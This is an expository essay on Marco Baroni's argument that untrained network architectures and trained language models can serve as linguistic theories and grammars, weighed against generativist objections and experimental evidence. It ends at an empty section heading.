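# Marco Baroni's case for deep networks as linguistic theories, and the generativist objections

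## What Baroni proposed, and the evidence he started from

In a 2022 book chapter, the computational linguist Marco Baroni proposed that linguists should treat deep neural networks as theories of language. A deep neural network is a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of connections between them. Machine translation and chatbots use such networks. Linguists mostly write their theories as rules and tree diagrams, so Baroni was asking them to accept a very different kind of theory alongside their own, which many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky refuse to do.

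Baroni earned his doctorate in linguistics at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2000, taught at Trento, joined Facebook's AI research group in 2016 and became a research professor at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in 2019, according to *Baroni, Marco*, his staff profile at ICREA, the Catalan institution that appointed him. His chapter, *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2022), first appeared as a preprint in June 2021, and he revised it in March 2022. It opens Lappin and Bernardy's collection *Algebraic Structures in Natural Language*, which has a 2023 copyright date but went on sale in December 2022.

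### The vocabulary

Generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky began, explains a language by an explicit grammar in its speakers' minds and by inborn limits on what such grammars can be. A grammar determines which sentences belong to a language. English includes *the kid is tired* but not *kid the tired is*. Generativists distinguish competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge under limits of memory, time and attention. Somebody who says *the keys on the table is mine* and then notices the mistake has made an error of performance, and noticing it is evidence that their competence is intact. A sentence is grammatical if the grammar allows it, while its acceptability is how good it sounds to speakers. For example, *the mouse the cat the dog chased caught died* is grammatical, but hardly anyone finds it acceptable.

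A language model is a network that learns to predict words from their context and thereby assigns probabilities to word sequences. Linzen and Baroni (2021), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, give the example *the children went outside to play*, where training should make *play* as probable as possible after the first five words. A network's architecture is its design, which is set before training. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, using gates to regulate what it keeps. A Transformer, which had displaced the LSTM by the time Baroni wrote, uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the words in its window.

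Any learner also has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some generalizations over others that fit the same data. A child who has heard only short sentences like *the kid is tired* could conclude either that the verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. The rule the child leans towards reveals a bias, which Baroni also calls a "prior". Generativists base the argument from the poverty of the stimulus on cases like this. They argue that if children hear too little to settle such questions but still come to know the answer, some of what they know must come from inborn biases.

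### Agreement at a distance

Baroni introduces his evidence with the sentence *The kid near the toys in the boxes is tired*. The verb is singular because *kid* is singular, although two plural nouns, *toys* and *boxes*, are closer to it. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes two possible rules. Under the linear rule, the verb agrees with the closest noun phrase, which here would give *are*. Under the hierarchical rule, it agrees with its grammatical subject. Both rules give the same result for *the kid is tired*, so telling them apart requires a sentence with a noun of a different number between the subject and the verb. Researchers call such nouns attractors because they also lead people into mistakes.

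To apply the hierarchical rule, a speaker has to treat *the kid near the toys in the boxes* as one unit with *kid* at its head. Nothing in the word string marks where that unit ends or which noun heads it, and its length has no fixed limit. Linguists therefore take long-distance agreement as evidence that speakers' knowledge concerns structure and not word order. For the same reason, it is a good test for networks, whose designers did not build in any preference for structure. The tester needs only a minimal pair, an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one respect (here *is* or *are*), and can check which sentence the network assigns the higher probability.

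Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, ran the first influential test of this kind. Their LSTM correctly predicted whether the coming verb would be singular or plural more than 99% of the time, and 82% of the time with four attractors between the subject and the verb. But they had trained it specifically on that task. Networks trained only to predict words did much worse, and Linzen and his colleagues concluded that word prediction was not enough for a network to learn the syntax.

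*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reopened the question. Baroni was on the team, and his chapter relies on this study more than on any other. The team trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, using about 90 million words of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. For the test, they searched collections of parsed sentences for constructions in which two words must agree in number with at least three words between them. Some pairs were a subject and its verb; others were two adjectives, or two verbs joined by *and*. The team gave the network each sentence up to the second agreeing word and counted it right if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one.

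A network could pass such a test by relying on meaning alone. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, it might only have learned that barking is something dogs do. So the team made nine nonsense versions of every sentence by replacing each content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The idea goes back to Chomsky's *colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which is grammatical but meaningless.

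| Percentage correct (chance is 50) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, real sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM that sees only five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

The bottom row all but rules out the idea that the networks had memorized common word sequences. In the row above it, an LSTM with a window of five words came within about three points of the full one in Russian and Hebrew, so much of the score there did not require tracking long-distance relations. Some constructions contain nearer clues. In the Italian for "a useless but at least festive and youthful film", every adjective is marked for number, so a network could predict the form of the last one from the one before. English, where the longer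 memory helped most, had the lowest scores, and the English test held just two constructions and 41 original sentences. On English nonsense sentences with a clause between subject and verb, accuracy was 68.7%. Baroni summarizes the results on real sentences as high accuracy "in all languages and for all constructions", which is generous, since the network got 67.5% on English verbs joined by a conjunction.

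For Italian, the team also gave the whole test to native speakers online. They chose the right form in 94.5% of the real sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, compared with 92.1% and 85.5% for the network. People and the network tended to do worse on the same sentences. Given the Italian for "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both attached "pedestrian" to "rules" and got the number wrong. This similarity does not hold reliably for newer models and finer measures. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared several Transformers with human reading times on sentences with attractors. Most showed the best-known human effect, but they also predicted many effects that people do not show, and no individual model predicted the reading times.

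### A shortcut through the test

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argued in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that a network can give the right answers by the wrong rule. They raised this objection against *BLiMP* (2019), a widely used collection of minimal pairs that Alex Warstadt and colleagues generated from templates to cover 12 grammatical phenomena of English. The three are generative linguists, and they were answering Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist who had argued earlier that year that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Piantadosi had cited work based on BLiMP as evidence that networks can learn syntax from fairly small amounts of text. They were not criticizing Baroni, whom they quote with approval against the view that networks are blank slates.

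Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of the subject-verb agreement pairs, the subject and verb are adjacent, as in *Most legislatures haven't disliked children*, so these pairs don't test agreement across a distance. The remaining third have a distracting noun, as in *A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes*, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would therefore get every pair right without using sentence structure. They grant that this does not prove that any model uses the rule, but they claim that we could not tell from a perfect score whether one does.

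The complaint about adjacent words does not apply to Gulordava's design, which required at least three words between the two that agree. The complaint about the leftmost noun applies in part. The sentences came from real text, so the subject need not come first, and in 45 of the 119 Italian originals the word that controls agreement is not a noun. The Russian test, which had the best scores, contained no subject-verb constructions. But the team did not screen out sentences where the leftmost-noun rule gives the right answer, and Baroni's own featured examples are of that type. *Kid* is the first noun in his sentence about the toys, and *carrot* is the first noun in his nonsense example, *The carrot around the lions for the disasters sings*.

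Baroni knew of the problem well before 2023. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) reports that other researchers had already suspected the networks of passing the first noun's number on to every verb, and Linzen and Baroni concede that LSTMs give that noun undue weight. His answer in 2019 was a study he co-wrote, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). The team examined the inside of Gulordava's network and found two units that carry the subject's number across the intervening words. A third unit, which tracks whether an embedded phrase is still open, helps to control them. A network that only copied the first noun's number would not need that third unit, so this is better evidence than any accuracy score. It is not decisive, because the team's agreement sentences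 (*the boys near the car greet the guy*) also begin with the subject, and other units in the same network simply follow the most recent noun.

Results on purpose-built sentences are also a reason for caution. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen in which LSTMs did almost perfectly when subject and verb were close but much worse on sentences like *The farmer near the parents smiles*, which has the same form as Baroni's example about the kid and the toys. Language models now write grammatical English, but according to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), they still seem to struggle with agreement in complex sentences that people also find hard. This may mean that they rely on narrower patterns instead of one general rule. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a harder test, with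 up to three attractors before the verb and the invented noun *wug* as the subject, but its template always places the subject first, so a model could still choose the right verb by matching it to the first noun.

### Were linguists paying attention?

Baroni thought that results like Gulordava's should have interested theoretical linguists, however they interpreted them, and he set out to show that they had not. On 27 May 2021 he went through the 514 citations that Google Scholar listed for the 2016 paper by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg. Six came from theoretical linguistics, broadly defined, and three of those were opinion pieces, one of them by Linzen. The same day he downloaded the papers on the front page of LingBuzz, an archive of linguistics preprints, and kept the 37 that he counted as theoretical. None cited any work on deep learning. A similar search in March of recent issues of three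 syntax-heavy journals had also found no such citations.

The second count is stronger evidence. Engineers publish a great deal, so the figure of six out of 514 may reflect how many engineers cited the paper more than how few linguists did. The lack of a single relevant reference in the second count's 37 papers is harder to explain away, though the sample is small, comes from one day, and was sorted by one person.

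The linguist Mark Dingemanse, who commented on the preprint within weeks, objects in *Linguistic roots of connectionism* (2021) that Baroni promises a very broad notion of theoretical linguistics and then equates it almost entirely with Chomsky's. Baroni, citing Shalom Lappin, states that ideas from theoretical linguistics played no role in the progress of deep learning for language. In response, Dingemanse points to a 1991 paper by Jeffrey Elman, a founder of the type of network from which the LSTM descends. Its bibliography lists functional and cognitive linguists such as Talmy Givón, George Lakoff and Ronald Langacker alongside Chomsky. Dingemanse adds that linguists outside the Chomskyan camp have long worked on memory storage and retrieval in language, a direction Baroni suggests networks might inspire. The criticism is fair, but Baroni kept the "no role" sentence in his March 2022 revision.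 The criticism weakens Baroni's counts less than it weakens that sentence, because Dingemanse allows that today's usage-based and cognitive linguists may not be drawing on deep learning much either.

This neglect has since ended. *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic theory and methods, calls the significance of language models an active area of research and lists Baroni and Piantadosi as advocates of a possible paradigm shift. In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an exchange on the subject. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to the commentators, argues that language models do not replace linguistic theories but do require linguists to rethink some approaches.

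### The proposal

Baroni blamed the silence on researchers who, like him, tested networks. He argued that they had never made clear what their results were supposed to tell a linguist, and that when they tried, they wrongly presented the networks as blank slates. He suggested that they present the networks as theories instead. In his view, an architecture that has not yet been trained on a particular language is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and the same network trained on one language is a grammar of that language. He defines a grammar as a computational system that takes an utterance and predicts whether an idealized speaker would accept it.

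Gulordava's team, for example, trained one type of network, the LSTM, on Wikipedia text in four languages. On Baroni's account, this produced four grammars from the space that the LSTM design allows. Generativists similarly hold that inborn limits define the possible human languages and that experience leads each child to a particular grammar. But an LSTM starts with gates and a running memory instead of the categories and trees that generativists propose.

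Baroni calls networks understood in this way "algorithmic linguistic theories". He does not define "algorithmic", but his usage suggests a theory in the form of a procedure that one can run. An LSTM turns each word into numbers, updates its memory and outputs a probability for every possible next word. It does this for any string, including sentences no linguist has considered, and its output is the theory's prediction. Traditional grammars also qualify, since Baroni counts symbolic theories and networks as two valid algorithmic approaches to competence. The scheme has a gap because a language model produces probabilities, while his definition requires acceptability judgments. He mentions in a note that researchers disagree about how to convert probabilities into judgments.

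Baroni expects networks and symbolic grammars to complement each other, whereas Piantadosi claims that language models refute Chomsky. Symbolic grammars deal elegantly with recursion, the embedding of phrases inside phrases. Networks should do better where language is fuzzy, as with words that have several related senses, or endings that attach to some words and not others for no clear reason. He suspects that his field's focus on long-distance agreement "might be misguided", because symbolic theories already handle agreement well.

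## The untrained network as a theory of the language learner

Baroni's first claim, that an untrained architecture is a theory of possible grammars, went against the way his own field explained its results. Researchers who tested networks usually treated them as blank slates, with no inborn knowledge of syntax. They reasoned that if the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is right, such a learner must fail to learn certain things from text alone, so each time a network learns one of these things, the case for an innate grammar gets weaker. Baroni collects several statements of this view, including Tal Linzen's comment to him that if a simulation shows there is plenty of data for learning some phenomenon, "maybe there's nothing to explain!"

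Baroni allows that the argument may have worked for the simple networks of the 1980s. But modern networks such as the LSTM and the Transformer have elaborate and very different designs even before training. If these differences had no effect on learning, engineers would have little reason to keep inventing architectures.

This only partly refutes the blank-slate argument. Some of the researchers he quotes say only that networks lack knowledge of syntax, and a learner can have strong biases unrelated to syntax. If a network like that learned English grammar from as much data as a child gets, generativists would still have to explain how it did so without built-in knowledge of syntax.

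### Four examples and two rules

Baroni's main evidence is an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*. They trained networks to turn an input string into an output, using so few examples that more than one rule would fit. In Baroni's version, the entire training set is:

- aabaa → b
- bbabb → a
- aaaaa → a
- bbbbb → b

A network could learn to output the middle letter, which Baroni calls the hierarchical rule, or the third letter, which he calls the linear rule. Both rules fit all the training data, but they give different answers on a longer string such as *aaabaaa*, where the middle letter is *b* and the third is *a*. Since the training data favours neither rule, the network's answer on such a string must come from its own biases.

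Baroni presents this as a small-scale version of Chomsky's argument about English questions. *The boy who is singing can dance* becomes *Can the boy who is singing dance?* A child who had heard only simple questions might instead move the first auxiliary verb and say *Is the boy who singing can dance?*, but children do not seem to consider that rule seriously. The analogy is loose, because finding the middle of a string is very different from finding the subject of a clause.

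Kharitonov and Chaabouni report results for longer strings than Baroni's, with four letters on each side of the middle one, so their linear rule was "output the fifth letter". They trained each of four architectures 100 times from different random starting points. One architecture was a CNN (convolutional network), which passes a narrow window along the input. They then counted the runs that followed one rule perfectly on strings of other lengths.

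Many runs followed neither rule perfectly, so they also used a finer measure called description length. After training the network on the four examples, they trained it on more answers generated by one of the rules, a few at a time. Before training on each batch, they recorded the probability *p* that the network assigned to each correct answer in it. The description length is the sum of −log *p* over these answers, so it is low when the network learns the rule easily.

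| Architecture | Runs that followed the middle-letter rule | Runs that followed the fifth-letter rule | Description length, middle letter | Description length, fifth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| CNN | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |

In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's figures, no run of the LSTM without attention followed the linear rule, and they conclude that it leans towards the hierarchical one. Baroni nevertheless reports a two-two split, with a strong linear preference in both this LSTM and the CNN, and Kodner and colleagues describe the result in the same way. But Baroni's argument requires only that two architectures learn different rules from the same data, and the CNN and the Transformer clearly do.

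A finding about dropout is more awkward for Baroni. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, and the results above come from runs with half the units off. Without it, neither LSTM showed a significant preference for either rule. The CNN still preferred the linear rule, and the Transformer still leaned towards the hierarchical one, though only 5% of its runs followed it perfectly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni think this explains why Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen, who used little dropout, had found that LSTMs generalize linearly when they learn to form English questions. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the English task to check. Either way, an LSTM's "innate" preference depends partly on its training, so Baroni's general theory has to include the training procedure as well as the architecture. Network size matters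 much less. The preference switched in only three of 136 settings with larger and smaller networks.

Another of their tasks separates the architectures even more sharply. They trained networks on a single example, mapping forty *a*'s to forty *b*'s, and then tested them on inputs of other lengths. Nearly every LSTM had learned to count, producing as many *b*'s as there were *a*'s, while nearly every Transformer and CNN produced forty *b*'s whatever the input.

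### Two camps, one citation

Both sides of the argument over Chomsky cite Baroni. Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, credits him with the view that language models are "bona fide linguistic theories". Piantadosi also argues against innate grammar on the grounds that the models succeed with a "relatively unconstrained" architecture. Kodner and colleagues reply that Piantadosi has taken only half of Baroni's claim, since Baroni's heading reads "Deep nets are linguistic theories, not blank slates". They are right about the citation, because Baroni's argument cannot support the idea that the architecture contributes little.

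Kodner and colleagues add an argument from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can acquire from given data with given resources. Results in this field show that the more possible grammars a learner has to consider, the more data or computation it needs, and that no feasible learner can acquire every computable language from arbitrary data. Piantadosi had cited a 2007 result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi about an ideal learner that seems to escape this limit, but Kodner and colleagues point out that this learner relies on calculations that no computer can carry out.

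They conclude that if networks ever learn from small amounts of data, it will be because of built-in biases, and they ask what these could be if not "some form of the Universal Grammar", the generativist name for the inborn limits on human languages. This last step goes too far, because the theorems show only that a successful learner must have some restriction, which need not be specific to language. Kharitonov and Chaabouni draw almost the opposite conclusion from their own result. The Transformer preferred the hierarchical rule although nobody had built that preference in, and they take this as support for the view of Jeffrey Elman and colleagues that human biases could likewise arise from low-level features of the brain. So Baroni's point shows only that networks have biases, and Piantadosi and the generativists still disagree about whether a child's biases are specific to language.

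### If a network can fit anything

Collins (2024), in *The simple reason LLMs are not scientific models*, objects that networks are too flexible to count as theories at all. He is answering Piantadosi, who had compared training a network to a physicist's choice between two laws of gravity. The physicist writes a single equation that covers both:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

Gravity weakens in proportion to distance if the measurements fit best with α near 1, and with the square of the distance if they fit best with α near 0, so setting α amounts to choosing a theory. Piantadosi argues that setting a network's billions of parameters also amounts to choosing a theory, and that the options include essentially any computational theory.

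Collins thinks this generality is the problem. Networks are universal function approximators, which means they can approximate any mathematical function by adding up many generic ones, as a Fourier series builds a curve out of waves. A Fourier series can match a share price as closely as a tide, so a good match is no evidence of what causes either. Collins does not address Baroni, but the objection also threatens Baroni's first claim, because a theory rules nothing out if the architecture's "space of possible grammars" contains every grammar.

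The letter-string results answer much of this. Universal approximation concerns what a large enough network can represent, whereas Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured what networks learn from four examples. Large enough CNNs and Transformers could represent both rules, yet every CNN run gave the fifth letter and no Transformer run did. Kharitonov and Chaabouni make the same distinction about counting. Earlier work had shown that LSTMs can count, and their own experiment showed that LSTMs are biased towards counting.

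The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, credits Baroni and Piantadosi with a related reply. The reply is that some universal approximators handle language far better than others, as the move from recurrent networks such as LSTMs to Transformers showed, and that we should be able to learn something about language from the difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because one advantage of Transformers is that they are easier to train on huge collections of text, since they need not process words in order. That advantage has little to do with how people learn.

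Generative grammar also uses tools this powerful. A rewriting rule replaces one string of symbols with another, for example "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase". With no restrictions on their form, such rules can generate any language whose sentences a computer program could list. Linguists kept the rules and looked for the right restrictions. Baroni can defend networks in the same way, but he then has to amend his definition of an architecture as "a space of possible grammars". An architecture is a theory because it makes some grammars easier to reach than others from given data, and the definition leaves this ranking out. Generativists also have the advantage that they can write their restrictions down, while Baroni has to find out by experiment which grammars a network reaches more easily.

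### The acquisition device

In 2025 the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published an exchange about Piantadosi's paper. Chesi (2025) opened it with *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* He finds Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky ruthless, "but generative linguists deserve it", and he concedes that there is evidence against the poverty of the stimulus.

In his closing remark to the exchange, Chesi (2025) argues that most critics of the claim that language models express theories have criticized trained models when they should be looking at architectures. He likens the trained model to an adult's grammar and, by implication, the architecture to the language acquisition device, the inborn system that allows a child to arrive at that grammar. No generative linguist would confuse the two. This analogy is very close to Baroni's proposal, put in terms that generativists already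 use.

The parallel changes what counts as evidence. A mistake by ChatGPT is evidence about one grammar that one network acquired from an enormous amount of text. To test the architecture as an acquisition device, researchers have to train it on roughly what a child hears and see whether it acquires the same grammar that children do. Both sides of the debate over nature and nurture have reason to care about the result, although Hao (2025), writing in the same exchange, doubts that either side can win because their perspectives are incommensurable. Researchers have begun to run this experiment.

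### Are the biases human ones?

Some generativists think the answer is already clear. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a reply to defenders of language models other than Baroni, argues that networks analyse flat strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures by a recursive procedure. The architectures do differ from what generativists propose, but we cannot infer from that alone what the networks will learn.

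The amount of training data is a stronger reason for doubt. Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with very different amounts of training. If a child hears 30,000 words a day, as they assumed, the two smallest models, an LSTM and a Transformer trained on speech to children, had received about 10 months of input. Three others had received between one and nine years. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) had received 320 and 730 years, and a LLaMA model that Meta released in 2024 had received more than 800,000. The team was answering Piantadosi rather than Baroni, as well as researchers who see networks as stand-ins for some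 future theory of learning with weaker linguistic biases than generativists assume.

They chose three patterns that English speakers know but seldom hear:

- In *Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?*, the boy is the object of both verbs. If one verb has its own object, as in *Mary loved Ann yesterday*, the question becomes ungrammatical.
- In *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon*, the word *who* likewise belongs to both *talking to* and *annoy*. The sentence fails if *you* follows *annoy*.
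- *Who did you say loves Sue?* is fine, but *Who did you say that loves Sue?* is not.

The last pattern shows why generativists find such cases persuasive. In a sample of 11,308 utterances addressed to children, researchers found 13 questions about the subject of a clause without *that* and none about the subject of a clause introduced by *that*. A child would somehow have to work out that the missing type is forbidden, not just rare.

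For each pattern, Ziv and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities at the word where the two diverge. A model passed if it gave the grammatical continuation a higher probability, by any margin. Every model except LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical continuation in the great majority of cases. LLaMA did better than chance, but it had so much training that its success is not evidence about children.

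The team calls its criterion extremely lenient, but it is harsh in one respect, because it compares two different words, and *you* is much more common after *annoy* than *soon* is. A network might have learned that *who* makes *you* less likely there and still rank *you* above *soon*. Comparing the probability of the same word in sentences with and without *who* would test this. The results are therefore good evidence that the smaller models have not reliably learned these patterns, but weaker evidence that they have learned nothing about them.

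Ziv and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Aditya Yedetore and colleagues, who had built the two models trained on speech to children. It found evidence that at least some networks do not learn the structural rule for English questions from their training data. Baroni's four letter strings imitate this rule. For Baroni, such failures would count against the LSTM and the Transformer as theories of how children learn language, but not against treating architectures as theories, since a theory ought to be able to fail.

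### Languages that nobody could speak

The same question arises with languages that no human community uses. Grindrod attributes a generativist argument about them to Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. On this argument, Universal Grammar makes some conceivable languages impossible for children to learn, but a language model could learn them just as well as English, so it must work quite differently from people. This turns Collins's worry about flexibility into a testable prediction.

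According to Ziv and colleagues, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the prediction in 2024 by training GPT-2 on ordinary English and on scrambled versions of it. They found that GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily, as measured by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. This suggests that a network without specifically linguistic biases might still favour human languages.

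Ziv and colleagues extended the test to Italian, Russian and Hebrew, using a Transformer and the Wikipedia collections that Gulordava's team had assembled. Some results agreed with Kallini's. Reversing each sentence from a random point onwards made English, Italian and Russian harder to learn. But swapping the first and third words of every sentence made all four languages easier to learn, and Italian was also easier backwards. Ordinary English was harder to learn than several altered versions of the other languages.

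The comparisons between languages are hard to interpret because the texts and vocabularies differ as well as the grammars. The word-swapping result is a bigger problem for Kallini's side, since it compares each language with a word-swapped version of itself. Even so, Ziv and colleagues call the inferences from these tests "particularly weak". A language may be absent from the world because it is awkward to communicate in or because of historical accident, and linguists have seldom studied changes as crude as reversing sentences. The evidence so far refutes the claim that networks learn every language equally well, but it does not show that the languages they learn easily are the human ones.

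### Changing theories for engineering reasons

If architectures are theories, a researcher should have a reason for choosing one. Baroni complains that his colleagues rarely do. He reviewed the papers on networks' linguistic abilities at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing networks. In 2018, 12 of the 13 papers studied LSTMs. In 2020, all nine studied Transformers, and only two included an LSTM for comparison. None explained the choice on linguistic or even engineering grounds, and a few cited earlier LSTM results in support without saying much about the difference in architecture. Researchers had switched because Transformers did better in applications such as translation. Baroni thinks that Transformers are, if anything, the less plausible model of a human listener, because they take in long stretches of text at once.

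The counting experiment shows why this habit is a problem. An LSTM and a Transformer can generalize in opposite ways from the same example, so a result about one is not evidence about the other. Baroni mentions exceptions, including Chris Dyer's group, which builds phrase structure into its networks.

Work on child-sized data has changed this only in part. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train models on an amount of text closer to what a child receives. That year, Kodner and colleagues doubted that such efforts would change a field that rewards performance, which had always come from more data. The competition did make small models available, and Ziv and colleagues used two of them. But for the Transformer they trained themselves, they chose a design because it had performed best in Yedetore's search, which is still not a linguistic reason. Yedetore's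 own two models come closer to what Baroni asked for, because they have different architectures but were trained on the same child-directed speech, so researchers can compare what each one learns.

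## The trained network as a grammar: does it capture competence?

Baroni's second claim is that a trained network is a grammar, which should predict what sentences an idealized speaker accepts. But a language model outputs probabilities, and an improbable sentence can be perfectly acceptable.

### From probabilities to judgments

A language model computes the probability of a string by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it:

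P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a researcher wants to compare *The kid near the toys in the boxes is* with the same string ending in *are*. The factors for the shared words cancel out, so only the verb matters. The network passes if

P(is | The kid near the toys in the boxes) > P(are | The kid near the toys in the boxes)

The figures in this table are invented, to show what can go wrong outside such a pair.

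| Next word | Grammatical? | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| is | yes | 0.03 |
| are | no | 0.006 |
| yodels | yes | 0.00001 |

This network passes because *is* is five times as probable as *are*. But the ungrammatical *are* is 600 times as probable as the grammatical *yodels*. Any cut-off low enough to accept *yodels* would also accept *are*.

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, considers this a basic defect. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, his December 2023 reply to Piantadosi, he describes asking ChatGPT whether *are* or *destroys* was the better continuation of *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday*. ChatGPT chose *are*. Katzir concludes that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to such models.

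Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer this kind of objection by asking how ordinary text comes about. A writer has a message *m* to express and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes a slip with some small probability ε. If there are K possible slips, then roughly

P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(version with one particular slip) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

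Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, and the probability of the message cancels. If writers made an error in one of every hundred sentences and there were ten possible errors, the grammatical version would be 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, however odd the message. This is why minimal pairs can work, and why the duck example is a poor test, since *are* and *destroys* belong to different messages.

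The approximation ignores the chance, sometimes large, that a faulty string is a slip for some other message. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*. The two differ by one letter, but *The moon emerge* is also one letter away from *The moon emerges*, which people are much more likely to write because Earth has one moon.

The team tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, differences in probability within a pair tracked differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not paired. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had taken this as a sign that models do not capture grammaticality, but on Hu's account probability would separate the sentences poorly even for a model with perfect knowledge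 of the grammar.

This supports the method that Gulordava's team used, but it does not give Baroni all he needs. His definition calls for a prediction about one utterance, whereas the method needs a second sentence for comparison. Whoever chooses that sentence must know what the first was meant to convey and what would count as a single error in it, or the comparison will not be fair. Baroni's grammar is therefore a network plus a rule for turning probabilities into judgments, and he has not supplied the rule. Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical does not solve the problem because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model whose training data lacked the word "grammatical" could have learned just as much about sentence structure and still be unable to answer.

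### Dupre's argument

A reliable rule of this kind would still not satisfy the philosopher Gabe Dupre. In *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* (2021), he responds to writers such as Jeffrey Elman and Peter Norvig, who hoped to learn about human language by examining networks. He does not discuss Baroni.

Dupre assumes that linguistics is a branch of psychology and that its subject is competence, which he treats as a function that builds sentence structures in the mind. Nobody can observe these structures. They pass through other systems before they become speech, including those that handle the speaker's intentions and the movements of the mouth. A network learns only from the strings that result. At best, it finds a function that generates all the acceptable strings and no others, and many different functions would do that.

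Researchers often assume that performance is competence plus noise, so that removing the ums and false starts leaves competence. Dupre gives two reasons to doubt this. First, speakers may have learned some everyday patterns as exceptions that their grammar does not generate, such as *Alejandro said what?* or *Saw Marcel at the shops earlier*. Nothing in a text marks these as exceptions, so a network would fit them like any other pattern. Second, speech leaves out much of a sentence's structure. On a standard generative analysis, *The team that the millionaire bought lost* contains a silent second copy of *the team* after *bought*, but a network could predict the words without representing that copy.

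To show how networks might have helped, Dupre compares *Mikhail wants to read regularly* with *Mikhail seems to read regularly*. They look alike, but Mikhail does both the wanting and the reading in the first, and only the reading in the second. Generative linguists traditionally analysed the first as "control", in which a silent pronoun is the subject of *read*, and the second as "raising", in which *Mikhail* starts out as the subject of *read* and moves to the front. One piece of evidence is that *It seems Mikhail reads regularly* is fine but *It wants Mikhail reads regularly* is not. In 1999 Norbert Hornstein argued that both sentences involve movement.

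Dupre thinks we would learn little about the dispute by training a network on ordinary text and checking whether it handles the two kinds of verb in the same way. The network would group the verbs in whatever way helped it to reproduce the text, whereas linguists also consider what children can learn, how the brain works and which analyses carry over to other languages.

Dupre's argument is persuasive as a warning against inferring human grammar from a network's internals, but less persuasive as a reason to ignore networks, because linguists depend on performance too. Most of their evidence consists of speakers' acceptability judgments, which are themselves a kind of performance. If competence and performance could "differ arbitrarily", as he puts it, those judgments would be unreliable evidence as well. He can reply that linguists have other evidence with which to correct the judgments,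 but then someone has to work out how competence and performance are related. Ramchand (2025), writing in the Italian exchange about Piantadosi, denies that language models are a rival theory but urges generative linguists to do this work.

### Does it reach Baroni?

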